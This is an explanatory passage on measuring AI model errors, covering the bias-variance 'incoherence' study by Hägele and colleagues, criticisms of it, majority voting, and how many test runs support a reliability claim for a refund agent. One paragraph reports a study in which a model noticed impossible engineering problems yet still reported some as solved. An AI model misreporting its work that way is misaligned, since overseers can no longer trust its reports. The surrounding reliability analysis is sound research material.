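| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a refund on every late request | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 98% |
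| Always refunds the same 2% of late requests | 0.02 | 0 | 0% |

Hägele and colleagues used this kind of calculation for programming tasks, scoring each automatic test of the code as a pass or fail. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question.

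The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made less variable errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance rose with size, but that trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step optimisation procedure. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so the larger ones came closer to the right objective but still pursued it inconsistently.

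### Objections to the bias-variance study

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence", which usually suggests confused reasoning. Here it means the share of a model's error that is random. A nearly perfect model whose few errors are random therefore counts as far more incoherent than a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues made clear that they were measuring the make-up of errors separately from their number.

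Error-incoherence is not fully separate from the error rate. For a single yes-or-no decision, it equals 1 − p, where p is the probability of error. If an agent's chance of wrongly issuing a refund falls from 20% to 2% on every late request, its error-incoherence rises from 80% to 98%, even though it makes a tenth as many mistakes. Error-incoherence is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate.

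The critics also thought the original announcement overemphasized the cases where larger models were more incoherent. The revised summary describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as "inconsistent", which fits the data better.

Another objection is that models reason longer on hard questions, and hard questions may produce more random mistakes. Hägele and colleagues had partly addressed this by comparing attempts at the same question. Errors varied more when the reasoning was longer than usual, although accuracy was about the same. A critic replied that a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one can, so the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models.

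One of the study's own results also suggests that long reasoning isn't the cause. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the variable share of errors for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may be a sign of uncertainty, which makes a model likely to give different answers on different runs. A shop could still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning, but limiting the agent's reasoning probably wouldn't make its decisions steadier.

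Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this only weakly. They tested models from 2025 on tasks with known answers. A model could make random mistakes on those tasks and still behave systematically badly in situations that nobody measured.

The distinction is useful now because the two kinds of error need different remedies. If an agent has an independent 20% chance of error each time it decides on a request, taking the majority of five decisions reduces that chance to about 6%. If it always makes the same mistake on that request, all five decisions will be wrong. The team confirmed on science questions that averaging several answers reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. The team notes that this is often impractical for actions, because an agent can't undo and repeat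 them. A refund agent, however, could make all five decisions before sending any money.

### How many runs are enough?

A careful measurement can become out of date. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 30 problems, each with a flaw that made it impossible to solve. The model rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. The researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or three runs had been too few to show its normal variation.

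Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability must state what counts as a failure, under which conditions the claim holds, and what evidence supports it. If the model, the prompt or a tool changes, engineers need to repeat the affected tests. For the refund desk, a failure could be any payment that the policy forbids, and the conditions could be written requests in English about orders in the shop's database.

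Showing that failures are rarer takes more tests. The chance of passing several independent tests in a row follows the same formula as the chance of finishing a long task without an error. At the usual 95% confidence level, five clean runs rule out only failure rates above 45%, and 20 clean runs rule out rates above 14%. To show that the agent grants fewer than one forbidden refund in 1,000 late requests, the shop would need to test it on about 3,000 late requests like those its customers actually send, without a single failure.
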